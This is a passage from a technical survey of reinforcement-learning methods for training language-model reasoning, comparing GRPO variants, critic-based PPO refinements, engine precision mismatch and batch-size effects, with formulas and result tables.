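**Overlong responses** are those that reach the length limit before the policy has finished. Giving them the reward for a wrong answer penalises reasoning that may have been sound. The researchers first left such responses out of the loss. They then added a gradual penalty to the reward:

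- 0 for responses of up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − |y|) / 4,096 between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens
- −1 beyond that

A correct response of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At 20,480 tokens it earns 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer earns.

The researchers added the rules one after another and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Version | Accuracy |
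|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + leaving out overlong responses | 36% |
| + asymmetric clipping | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + token-level averaging | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling, which discards groups with uniform rewards, accounts for 8 of the 20 points. The smaller gains are harder to interpret because AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the table does not include run-to-run variance. The gain from each rule may also depend on which rules were already in place. Yu and colleagues kept token-level averaging mainly because it made training more stable and made length grow more regularly.

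### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that two divisions in GRPO bias the gradient.

The first is the division by response length. In the earlier example with two correct responses out of eight, a wrong response had an advantage of −0.58. Divided over 500 tokens, that is −0.00116 per token, and over 5,000 tokens it is a tenth of that. The longer a wrong response is, the less the policy is penalised per token. Among correct responses, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

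The second is the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes both divisions:

(1/G) Σ_i Σ_t min( w_{i,t} (R_i − R̄), clip(w_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) (R_i − R̄) )

where R̄ is the group's mean reward. In code, the trainer divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length. DAPO's formula still divides by the group's total length, so a token counts for less on a prompt whose responses are long. It also keeps the standard deviation.

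Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on MATH problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. With GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO made wrong responses much shorter and left accuracy about the same.

The length divisor can therefore cause part of the growth in response length that many researchers saw in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and took as a sign that the model was learning to check its own work. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning.

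Open-source PPO code had the same length bias as GRPO. All five implementations that the researchers examined divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

### CISPO

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports that GRPO failed to encourage long reasoning in a model with 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active for each token. Controlled tests identified clipping as the main cause. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the point where a solution changes direction, but the pretrained model rarely wrote them. The first update on a batch could raise their probabilities past the clipping limit, after which they contributed nothing to the other 15 updates. DAPO's higher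 limit did not help enough. DeepSeek's researchers had set the clipping parameter ε to 10 for a similar reason.

CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization) limits the weight but keeps the gradient. It maximises

(1/Σ_i |y_i|) Σ_i Σ_t sg( clip(w_{i,t}, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) ) A_i log π(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})

where sg means that the trainer treats the clipped weight as a constant when it differentiates. Suppose a token with a positive advantage has doubled in probability, so its weight is 2. PPO's gradient for it is zero. With an upper limit of 1.28, CISPO multiplies the token's log-probability gradient by 1.28 instead of 2. MiniMax set no effective lower limit.

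Truncating the weights adds a small bias but lowers variance. It also removes PPO's safeguard, so a token's probability can keep rising during the remaining updates. Lambert describes CISPO as a return to a REINFORCE-style objective, with the truncated weight limiting how much the correction can amplify a token's gradient.

MiniMax compared CISPO with DAPO and GRPO by training Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics data. CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half the steps and did better than both at equal steps. CISPO also used DAPO's dynamic sampling and length penalty, so the comparison with DAPO isolates the effect of clipping better than the comparison with GRPO does.

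### GSPO and mixture-of-experts models

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that GRPO could make very large models collapse permanently. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the clipping limits did not rescue the run.

They blame the token-level weights, arguing that importance weighting works by averaging over many samples, whereas GRPO draws only one token at each position. REINFORCE also relies on single samples, which average out over many responses, so this objection is not decisive on its own. A more basic problem is that a token's weight does not account for changes in the probabilities of the other tokens in the response.

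The complete correction is the product of all the token weights, which, as Shah and colleagues noted, is too noisy for long responses. If an update makes each token of a 5,000-token response only 0.1% more likely, the product is 1.001^5,000, or about 148. GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) therefore takes the root that corresponds to the response's length:

s_i = ( π(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x) )^(1/|y_i|)

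This is the geometric mean of the token weights, 1.001 in the example. GSPO uses it in place of w for every token and clips whole responses. The clipping limits are narrow, 1 − 0.0003 and 1 + 0.0004, so a response with s = 1.001 and a positive advantage is excluded from the update. A 5,000-token response reaches these limits when its probability falls to 22% of its old value or rises to 7.4 times that value.

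The next table compares the rules.

| Method | Divides by standard deviation | Length divisor | Importance weight | Effect of passing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Response length | Per token | Token loses its gradient |
| DAPO | Yes | Group's total length | Per token | Token loses its gradient |
| Dr. GRPO | No | Constant | Per token | Token loses its gradient |
| CISPO | Yes | Group's total length | Per token | Weight stays at the limit |
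| GSPO | Yes | Response length | Geometric mean over the response | Whole response loses its gradient |

GSPO thus keeps both of the divisions that Liu and colleagues removed.

The researchers tested GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. After a single update, about 10% of the experts picked for the same response were different. A token's probability can then jump even though the model's parameters have barely changed, which makes its importance weight erratic.

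GRPO converged properly on this model only with Routing Replay, in which the trainer records which experts the old policy used and makes the new policy use the same ones when computing the importance weights. This takes extra memory and communication, and may restrict what the model can learn. GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay and, for the same compute, reached higher accuracy than GRPO did with it, even though GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens.

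Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) attributes the benefit more simply to clipping whole responses. It compares training runs of the same kind of model with and without GSPO's importance weights, keeping the clipping in both, and the learning curves mostly overlap. This is expected from the formula, because GSPO's clipping limits are so narrow that a response that survives clipping usually has a weight very close to 1, and multiplying by it changes almost nothing.

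*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that using one weight for the whole response obscures which tokens deserve credit, and that tight clipping can slow learning. Zheng and colleagues had already proposed a variant that allows a different advantage for each token. *HISPO* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, computing weights for segments of a response.

### When sampling and training software disagree

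Reinforcement learning usually uses one engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, to generate responses and another, such as Megatron, to compute gradients. Both use the same parameters, but they order and round their calculations differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. Even the first update on a new batch is therefore slightly off-policy.

How much this matters depends on whether the errors cancel. If each token's log-probability is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.001, the total over 5,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.07, which changes the response's probability by about 7%. If every error is 0.001 in the same direction, the probability again changes by a factor of about 148.

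In mixture-of-experts models, a small rounding difference can become a large error. When two experts have nearly equal scores, the difference can make the training and sampling engines choose different ones. Compressing the sampling model to save memory makes this worse. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a compressed model that switched experts while generating responses. MiniMax found that a precision mismatch between its two engines kept the reward from growing at all.

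Trainers usually recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training engine. The importance weights then start at exactly 1, but the responses still come from the inference engine's distribution. The complete weight for a token is a product of two ratios:

π_new(train) / π_old(inference) = [ π_new(train) / π_old(train) ] × [ π_old(train) / π_old(inference) ]

Recomputing the probabilities gives the first ratio and leaves out the second.

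**Truncated importance weights** restore the second ratio but cap it at a constant C. If the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the inference engine gave it 0.001, the ratio is 20, and setting C to 2 reduces it to 2. As in CISPO, the cap prevents a few tokens from dominating the update but leaves some bias. *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training* (2025) proposed this correction for the mismatch between engines.

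**Higher precision** reduces the training-inference mismatch itself. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, while the older float16 stores 10. Float16's rounding steps are therefore eight times finer, but it covers a narrower range of values. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that switching to float16 largely removed the mismatch and made training more stable.

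**Routing replay** can also work between engines if the trainer reuses the inference engine's choice of experts. This removes the jumps that occur when the two engines choose different experts, but not the ordinary rounding errors.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could use the inference engine's probabilities directly, because small errors affect a whole response's likelihood less than a single token's. This is plausible for random errors, since averaging over 5,000 tokens reduces an error of 0.001 to about 0.00001. But averaging does not reduce a consistent error of 0.001, which is more than twice GSPO's upper clipping margin of 0.0004.

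### Final performance, speed and the case for simplicity

A rule can raise the accuracy that training eventually reaches, or it can reach the same accuracy sooner. A comparison over a limited number of steps, such as MiniMax's, cannot always tell the two apart. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) separates them by fitting a curve to each run:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

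Here R(C) is the pass rate after using compute C, R_0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which half of the possible gain has been reached, and B controls how steep the curve is.

The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Loss averaging, advantage normalisation and the order of training data mostly affected speed. The ceiling was higher with CISPO or GSPO than with DAPO's loss, and computing the model's output layer in 32 bits raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. On this evidence, a change in numerical precision can matter more than several of the algorithmic rules. However, the ceilings are extrapolations that assume the curve holds beyond the measured compute.

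*Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tests the rules separately in one code base and finds that their value depends on the starting model. Token-level averaging helped pretrained models but did little for instruction-tuned ones. The paper recommends adding only two rules to PPO's loss, used without a critic: averaging the loss at the token level, and computing advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This combination did better than GRPO and DAPO. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation also avoids giving each prompt its own scale, which Liu and colleagues had objected to in GRPO.

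*JustRL* (2025) makes the strongest case for a simple training recipe. It trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models in a single stage with the same fixed hyperparameters, using about half the compute of more elaborate methods. The models reached average accuracies of 54.9% and 64.3% over nine mathematics benchmarks. They improved steadily for over 4,000 training steps, and adding a length penalty or a more forgiving answer checker could make the results worse.

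*JustRL* still uses asymmetric clipping, so its recipe differs from plain GRPO. Its models had also learned long reasoning before reinforcement learning began, while DAPO started from a pretrained model, so a length penalty might help one type of model and restrict the other. *JustRL* therefore shows that small reasoning models can do without most of the extra rules, but not that a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model or a large mixture-of-experts model can.

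The prompt format can also distort such comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 38.2% when it received only the question, 26.5% with the usual Qwen format and 0.0% with the format used for R1. Training on suitable questions brought a 1.5-billion-parameter version to roughly 40% with all three formats. A run that starts with an unsuitable format can therefore show a large gain while mostly recovering what the model could already do.

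### Weighting successes and failures

By 2026 there were dozens of formulas for the advantage. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of them change the balance between correct and wrong responses, the emphasis on easy or hard prompts, and the overall size of the gradient all at once. When one formula beats another, it is unclear which change was responsible.

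For rewards of 0 and 1, they write the update for a prompt as

m_S × (average gradient of correct responses) − m_F × (average gradient of wrong responses)

With a group-mean baseline, both m_S and m_F equal p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. In the group with two correct responses out of eight, each correct one gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so each side totals 1.5 in absolute value. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes both masses to √(p(1 − p)) but keeps them equal.

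To test the effect of the balance alone, the researchers divided only the weight on wrong responses by a number δ. With δ = 0.5, each wrong response in the example gets a weight of −0.5 instead of −0.25. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 25,000 programming problems.

With δ above 1, successes dominated and entropy collapsed. The researchers say this happened because correct solutions are similar, so reinforcing them concentrates the policy on a narrow set of responses. Xiong and colleagues had seen the same fall in entropy when they trained only on correct responses.

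With δ below 1, entropy stayed high and the model learned quickly at first, but the reward later declined and the model solved fewer problems when given 100 attempts at each. The changes to the output layer's weights mostly collapsed into a single direction. Wrong responses differ in so many ways that their gradients largely cancel, leaving a shared component that suppresses text other than code. High entropy was therefore not a reliable sign of healthy training, and across the methods tested it did not correlate with success within 100 attempts.

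FADE adjusts the weights during training according to the policy's entropy and success rates. It reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed formula on the smaller model and 2,000 steps earlier on the larger one. FADE removes the need to choose one balance for the whole run, but it adds another controller that reacts to a noisy training process.

### Practical failures in small runs

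Some failures that look like algorithmic instability come from software. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five models of 70 to 410 million parameters with PPO on three text collections. In some set-ups, the training library marked the low-rank adapters as frozen without warning, so the model never changed even though the policy generated responses and the trainer computed a loss. The researchers fixed this by merging the old adapter into the model and attaching a new one.

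They also saw importance weights above 1 million in models with fewer than 200 million parameters when they used bfloat16. They attribute this to subtracting two similar log-probabilities, and they switched the whole PPO loop to 32 bits. Rounding a single token's log-probability cannot explain weights that large, because bfloat16 values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, and one such step changes the weight by only about 6%. Errors earlier in the network, or another fault that the switch also removed, must have contributed.

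In a third failure, the model collapsed into incoherent text when the reward model made large errors. The safeguards normalise rewards and clip them at three standard deviations, skip any small batch whose average importance weight exceeds 5, and restore the previous parameters if any value becomes infinite or undefined. With all the fixes in place, every run remained stable, but PPO improved on the supervised model only when that model was already fluent and the reward could distinguish good text from bad.

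*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava et al., 2026) argues that training without a critic, as GRPO does, can be more sensitive to reward scaling, clipping, the KL coefficient and group size. The study trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with groups of 4 and 16, using two seeds. After training on GSM8K, DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on a harder version of the test rose from 25.6% to 40.3% with groups of 4, but only to 30.8% with groups of 16. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model did slightly better with groups of 16, which shows that the best group size varies between models. The study had no PPO runs, so it doesn't show that a critic would have made training less sensitive.

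Evaluation can hide such failures. Verma, who worked with one or a few GPUs, reports a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. In another case, a ranking of models based on 36 test questions changed when the test grew to 500. Yu and colleagues saw a milder version of the first problem at a much larger scale. Their final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems.

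## 2025 to 2026: value networks return

Most open-source developers had stopped using value networks by 2025. A survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, found that methods without value networks still dominated the research, although some researchers argued that value networks help on long tasks.

The weaknesses of group baselines mattered more as tasks grew longer. A task may take dozens of terminal commands and tens of thousands of tokens but produce only a single pass-or-fail result. A critic can in principle assign credit to individual steps and remove the need to wait for the slowest rollout in a group.

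Longer responses can also make the gradient noisier. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the variance of REINFORCE without a baseline. The log-probability gradient of a response is a sum of H terms, one per token. Each term has mean zero given the preceding text, so the cross terms vanish in expectation. The expected squared norm of the sum is therefore at most CH, where C bounds the expected squared norm of each term. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the gradient estimate is also at most CH. This upper bound allows the variance to grow in proportion to H but does not prove that it does.

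### Why critics failed on long responses

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traced PPO's failures on long reasoning to two problems with the critic and introduced a method called VC-PPO.

One problem is biased initialisation. A critic copied from a reward model starts out with low values for unfinished responses. Suppose its predictions rise by 0.05 at every token because the response looks more complete. Every one-step score δ is then 0.05. With λ = 0.95, GAE gives a token far from the end an advantage of 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, whether or not the token helped. VC-PPO corrects this by pretraining the critic.

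The other problem, which also affected DeepSeek's PPO runs, is that at λ = 0.95 the final reward has almost no weight in the advantages of early tokens in a long response. A critic trained with the same λ has the same problem, because its targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of its own later predictions. VC-PPO therefore uses a separate λ for each network, usually 1 for the critic, which makes the observed final reward the target for every prediction. This target is noisy, but the critic can average the noise over many responses. The policy keeps a lower λ to reduce variance.

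VAPO (2025) uses both remedies and also adjusts the policy's λ to the length H of each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

The final reward then keeps a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token, however long the response is. With α = 0.5, this weight is 14%, and λ is 0.998 for a 1,000-token response and 0.9998 for a 10,000-token one. If λ stayed at 0.998 for the longer response, the weight would fall to two billionths.

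This sensitivity may explain why earlier researchers thought it best to ignore the critic's later predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues and DeepSeek both got their best PPO results with λ = 1, but the next highest value either reported was 0.95. Venkatraman and colleagues tried 0.999888, which leaves 40% of the final reward at the first token of an 8,192-token response. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, this value gave clearly higher rewards, averaged over two seeds, than λ = 1.

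### When to use the critic's predictions

Even a well-designed critic predicts poorly at first. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, measure its quality by explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

where R is the final reward and V is the critic's prediction. A perfect critic has an EV of 1, and a constant prediction has an EV of 0. When Pan and colleagues trained a model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the EV stayed low for about 150 steps, while the gradients were large and the success rate was unstable. To check that poor predictions cause poor performance, they added random noise to a trained critic on another game, FrozenLake. Performance fell steadily as they added more noise.

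The sign of EV shows whether the critic is a better baseline than the mean reward. Write S for the variance of the true value across partial responses, N for the average variance of the reward once the partial response is known, and E for the variance of the critic's errors. If those errors are independent of what happens later in the response, Var(R) = S + N and Var(R − V) = E + N. Therefore

EV = (S − E) / (S + N)

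EVPO (explained variance policy optimization) computes the critic's explained variance (EV) for each prompt's group of rollouts. EV is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. EVPO uses the critic as the baseline if EV is positive, and the group mean otherwise.

For example, suppose a policy solves a problem half the time. Halfway through, half of its responses have an 80% chance of success and the rest have a 20% chance, so S is 0.09 and N is 0.16. The table shows the variance of the advantage at that point for an accurate and an inaccurate critic, assuming the trainer knows the mean reward exactly.

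| Baseline | Critic error of 0.2 (EV = 0.20) | Critic error of 0.4 (EV = −0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Critic | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| EVPO's choice | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Best mixture of the two | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Pan and colleagues prove that the switching rule never gives a higher advantage variance than the better of the two baselines. The proof assumes that the trainer knows the sign of EV, but an estimate from a small group of rollouts can have the wrong sign. EV is also unaffected by constant errors. A critic that overrates every partial response by 5 has the same EV as one without this error, but it adds a lot of noise to the gradient unless the trainer re-centres the advantages.

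EVPO had the highest success rate on all four tasks that Pan and colleagues tested. They used Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion parameters for mathematics and 3 billion for the other tasks.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

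These are each method's best validation results, from 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. In mathematics, EVPO's lead over GRPO equals about one problem. Its lead on Sokoban is much larger, although a more stable variant of PPO reached 45.5% there.

A mixture of the two baselines would do better still, as the last row of the variance table shows. Pan and colleagues considered the ideal mixture impossible to compute because it depends on the unknown true values. TETHER, a method from Venkatraman and colleagues, estimates it by regression. Its baseline is

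b = (1 − ρ) × (mean reward of the other responses) + ρV

and the trainer chooses the ρ that best predicts the observed rewards. If the critic's errors are unrelated to the true values and the mean reward is accurate, the best ρ is S/(S + E), which is the ideal weight. In the example, ρ is 0.69 for the accurate critic and 0.36 for the inaccurate one, so even a critic with a negative EV deserves some weight.

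TETHER starts with ρ = 0 and smooths its estimates over successive batches. To keep the gradient unbiased, it never uses a batch's own rewards to set that batch's ρ. It did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It also beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and formal mathematics proofs, matched it on CodeIO, which tests reasoning about programs, and did worse on Sudoku.

Sudoku was also where the ordinary critic did worst, yet ρ rose highest there, which means the critic eventually became a good predictor. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a bad critic early in training slows the policy's progress, and that a good critic later cannot fully make up for this. They had pretrained the critic for only 20 steps.

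### Giving the critic the answer

A critic judging a half-finished Sudoku has to work out whether the grid can still be solved, which is nearly as hard as solving it. If the critic is also given the solution, it only has to compare the two grids. Venkatraman and colleagues use the term "privileged value function" for a critic that receives information hidden from the policy.

Like other baselines, one that uses the hidden information leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that information is independent of the next token given the text so far. The proof for ordinary baselines weights each token by the policy's probability for it, and it still holds because knowing the hidden information does not change that probability. A reference answer meets this condition. The other responses to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it, because the policy samples each response independently.

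The response's own final reward is not a suitable input for the critic, because a critic that received it could predict it perfectly. Every advantage would then be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

Extra information can only improve the best possible prediction of the reward, but a real critic may not learn to use it. Venkatraman and colleagues tested critics given such information, called privileged critics, in four settings with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used λ = 1 throughout so that an inaccurate critic could not bias the gradient.

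| Task | Responses per prompt | Hidden information | Reward with an ordinary critic | Reward with a privileged critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | Correct answer | Levelled off early | Higher than with the ordinary critic |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | Correct answer | Above the group mean | Highest, by a small margin |
| CodeIO | 4 | Other three responses and their rewards | Slightly below the group mean | Highest |
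| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | Solved grid | Below the group mean | Highest, with the largest gain over the ordinary critic |

The results are averages over two seeds for Reasoning Gym and three for the other tasks. They measure reward during training, not performance on new problems. All methods used the same number of rollouts, but the critics needed extra compute.

Better predictions from the critic do not always lead to a better policy. Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using either a critic that saw a reference answer and solution or one that did not. At the last token, the critic with the reference explained 97% of the variance in reward, compared with 53% for the one without it. But the trained policies' accuracy on validation problems differed by at most 0.9 points at every batch size. The two critics predicted reward almost equally well near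 the start of a response and differed most near the end, when the policy had already made most of its decisions.

### Truncated responses and noisy returns

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, identify two further ways a critic can destabilise training. One involves overlong responses, which the trainer truncates at the length limit. DAPO's developers had tried leaving these responses out of the policy update. Leaving them out of the critic's training too, as a trainer using PPO might naturally do, changes what the policy learns to maximise.

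Let C be the set of responses that finish within the limit, and P(C) the probability that the policy writes one of them. The expected reward given completion is

E[R | C] = Σ_{y∈C} π(y|x) R(x, y) / P(C)

The quotient rule gives its gradient:

∇E[R | C] = (1/P(C)) [ Σ_{y∈C} ∇π(y|x) R(x, y) − E[R | C] ∇P(C) ]

Since ∇P(C) = Σ_{y∈C} ∇π(y|x), both terms are sums over the same responses. Combining them and replacing ∇π with π ∇ log π gives

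∇E[R | C] = E[ (R(x, y) − E[R | C]) ∇ log π(y|x) | C ]

The right-hand side is the average policy update when the trainer uses only completed responses and the baseline is E[R | C]. A critic trained only on completed responses learns to predict this baseline. Removing truncated responses from the training data of both networks therefore maximises the reward given completion and does not directly discourage truncation.

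For example, suppose a policy can reason briefly or at length. Brief reasoning always finishes and is correct half the time. Long reasoning finishes 20% of the time, and when it finishes, it is correct 90% of the time. Truncated responses get zero reward, so the average reward is 0.5 for brief reasoning and 0.18 for long reasoning. Suppose also that one parameter controls the choice, as in the two-response policy, and that the critic predicts its target exactly.

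| Truncated responses left out of | Gradient for long reasoning at 50% | Final share of long reasoning | Final truncation rate | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither network | −0.08 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Policy update only | −0.02 | 31% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Both networks | +0.06 | 100% | 80% | 0.18 |

Filtering truncated responses out of both the policy's and the critic's training data drives the policy towards the worse strategy, because that strategy's reward is 0.9 when the response is completed. If the critic keeps the truncated responses, its baseline is lower, so completed responses get larger advantages, which pushes the policy towards finishing. The update is still biased, and training settles on a mixture of the two strategies.

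Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on open-ended programming problems. When they filtered truncated responses out of both the policy and value updates, the reward for completed responses rose, but almost every response eventually hit the length limit. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly, presumably because truncated responses added noise to the policy update. Filtering only the policy update worked best, though the reward still dropped suddenly near step 160. The proof treats each response as a single action, so its exact result may not hold when advantages differ between tokens.

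The second cause of instability is that rewards vary more for some prompts than for others. If the critic predicts V and observes the reward R, the expected squared length of its gradient is proportional to

(V − E[R])² + Var(R)

As the critic improves, the first term shrinks and the second remains. Suppose the critic perfectly predicts the mean reward for each of two prompts, whose rewards have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.25. The second prompt still typically produces gradients five times as large as the first.

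EasyPPO, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, makes three changes to PPO:

- It leaves truncated responses out of the policy update only.
- It divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, with a minimum so that prompts with almost identical rewards do not get huge weights.
- It splits each batch into four parts for the critic and limits the gradient's length separately in each part, so that an extreme response shrinks the update from only a quarter of the batch.

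The weights are positive and depend only on the prompt, so they don't change which values of V minimise the critic's expected loss. Smaller parts of a batch average out less noise, and in one test, splitting the batch without the noise weighting turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse.

The table shows each method's best validation score on open-ended programming (FrontierCS), mathematics (AIME 2024) and question answering with a search engine (Search-R1).

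| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, filtering the policy update only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| PPO with a categorical critic | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without one auxiliary loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO scored 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points higher than PPO. The comparison used only one run per method on each task, and the gain on AIME amounts to less than half a problem. The evidence that EasyPPO is more stable is somewhat stronger. On FrontierCS, Zhou and colleagues ran EasyPPO and PPO with policy-only filtering three times each, starting from different critics. Two of the three runs with policy-only filtering collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did.

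The comparison contains only PPO variants, so it does not show that EasyPPO outperforms GRPO. EasyPPO also samples 16 or 32 responses per prompt to estimate the reward's standard deviation, so the trainer still has to wait for slow groups.

### Other repairs and smaller critics

Other researchers changed the critic's output or its training data. *Start Classifying* (2026) proposed a categorical critic for language models. This critic predicts a probability for each of many ranges of reward instead of a single number. Zhou and colleagues gave it 101 ranges. It scored higher than standard PPO on the search task and lower on the other two. On FrontierCS, its explained variance approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, so high explained variance does not by itself show that training is healthy.

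*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) addresses value flattening, in which a critic's predictions change too little within a response to separate good steps from bad ones. With λ = 1, all the tokens in a response have the same target, and the paper proposes training the critic on only some of those tokens. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combines ideas from several of these methods, including separate λ values and privileged information.

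Some developers have also added critics to their own training recipes. JustRL had worked without one, but *JustRL-II* (2026) uses a critic to train small models on reasoning of up to 128,000 tokens. The critic learns to predict rewards that exclude length penalties.

A critic does not have to be a second full-size network. SAPO, a 2026 method for training agents, shares most of the policy's layers with the critic. Choi and colleagues go further with POISE, which uses linear regression on numbers that the policy has already computed. Hidden states, the internal vectors that a model computes at each token, contain information about how hard a problem is and whether an answer is likely to be correct. POISE works like this:

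1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. For each response, the trainer averages the hidden states over the last few prompt tokens and the last few reasoning tokens, and measures how uncertain the policy was about each token.
3. A linear model predicts the policy's average reward on the prompt from these numbers. Each response's baseline is the prediction made from the other response, which keeps the gradient unbiased.
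4. After computing the advantages, the trainer updates the linear model on recent responses, using the reward of one response as the target for the other.

If each hidden state has 2,560 numbers, the linear model has about 5,000 weights, compared with billions in a full-size critic. Choi and colleagues found that the linear model predicted success rates about as well as a separate language model did, and often better. The comparison favours POISE because the separate model received only the prompt, while the linear model also used information from a finished response.

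The POISE paper reports experiments with Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, trained on tasks from six domains. It reports that POISE outperformed DAPO with eight responses per prompt for the same compute and was more stable. POISE reduces group size, but its baseline is the same for every token in a response, so, unlike a token-level critic, it cannot assign credit to individual steps.

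### When a critic beats a group

Most of these studies compare methods at a single batch size. VAPO, for instance, used 512 responses per update. Wei and colleagues varied batch size, task length and PPO's reliance on its critic across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy loss, but PPO sampled one rollout per prompt and GRPO usually sampled 16.

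Their theory measures how closely a batch's gradient points in the direction of the true gradient, using the cosine of the angle between them. For a batch of B rollouts, the expected cosine is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the cosine that the method would reach with unlimited data, and ν is the variance from a single rollout divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Relying on an imperfect critic can lower both. A lower ν helps most in small batches, but a lower c limits the result at any batch size.

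Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 100 rollouts, the expected cosine is 0.24 for PPO and 0.16 for GRPO. With 10,000 rollouts, it is 0.76 for PPO and 0.85 for GRPO. The two are equal at about 4,300 rollouts. If PPO relied less on its critic and had c = 0.95 and ν = 2,000, GRPO would need about 16,500 rollouts to match it.

Wei and colleagues varied PPO's reliance on the critic by setting α in VAPO's formula for λ to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. These values give the final reward a weight of about 0.005%, 14% and 51%, respectively, at the first token of a long response. The table shows average test scores for Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics and for Qwen3.5-4B on tasks in a computer terminal.

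| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
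| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
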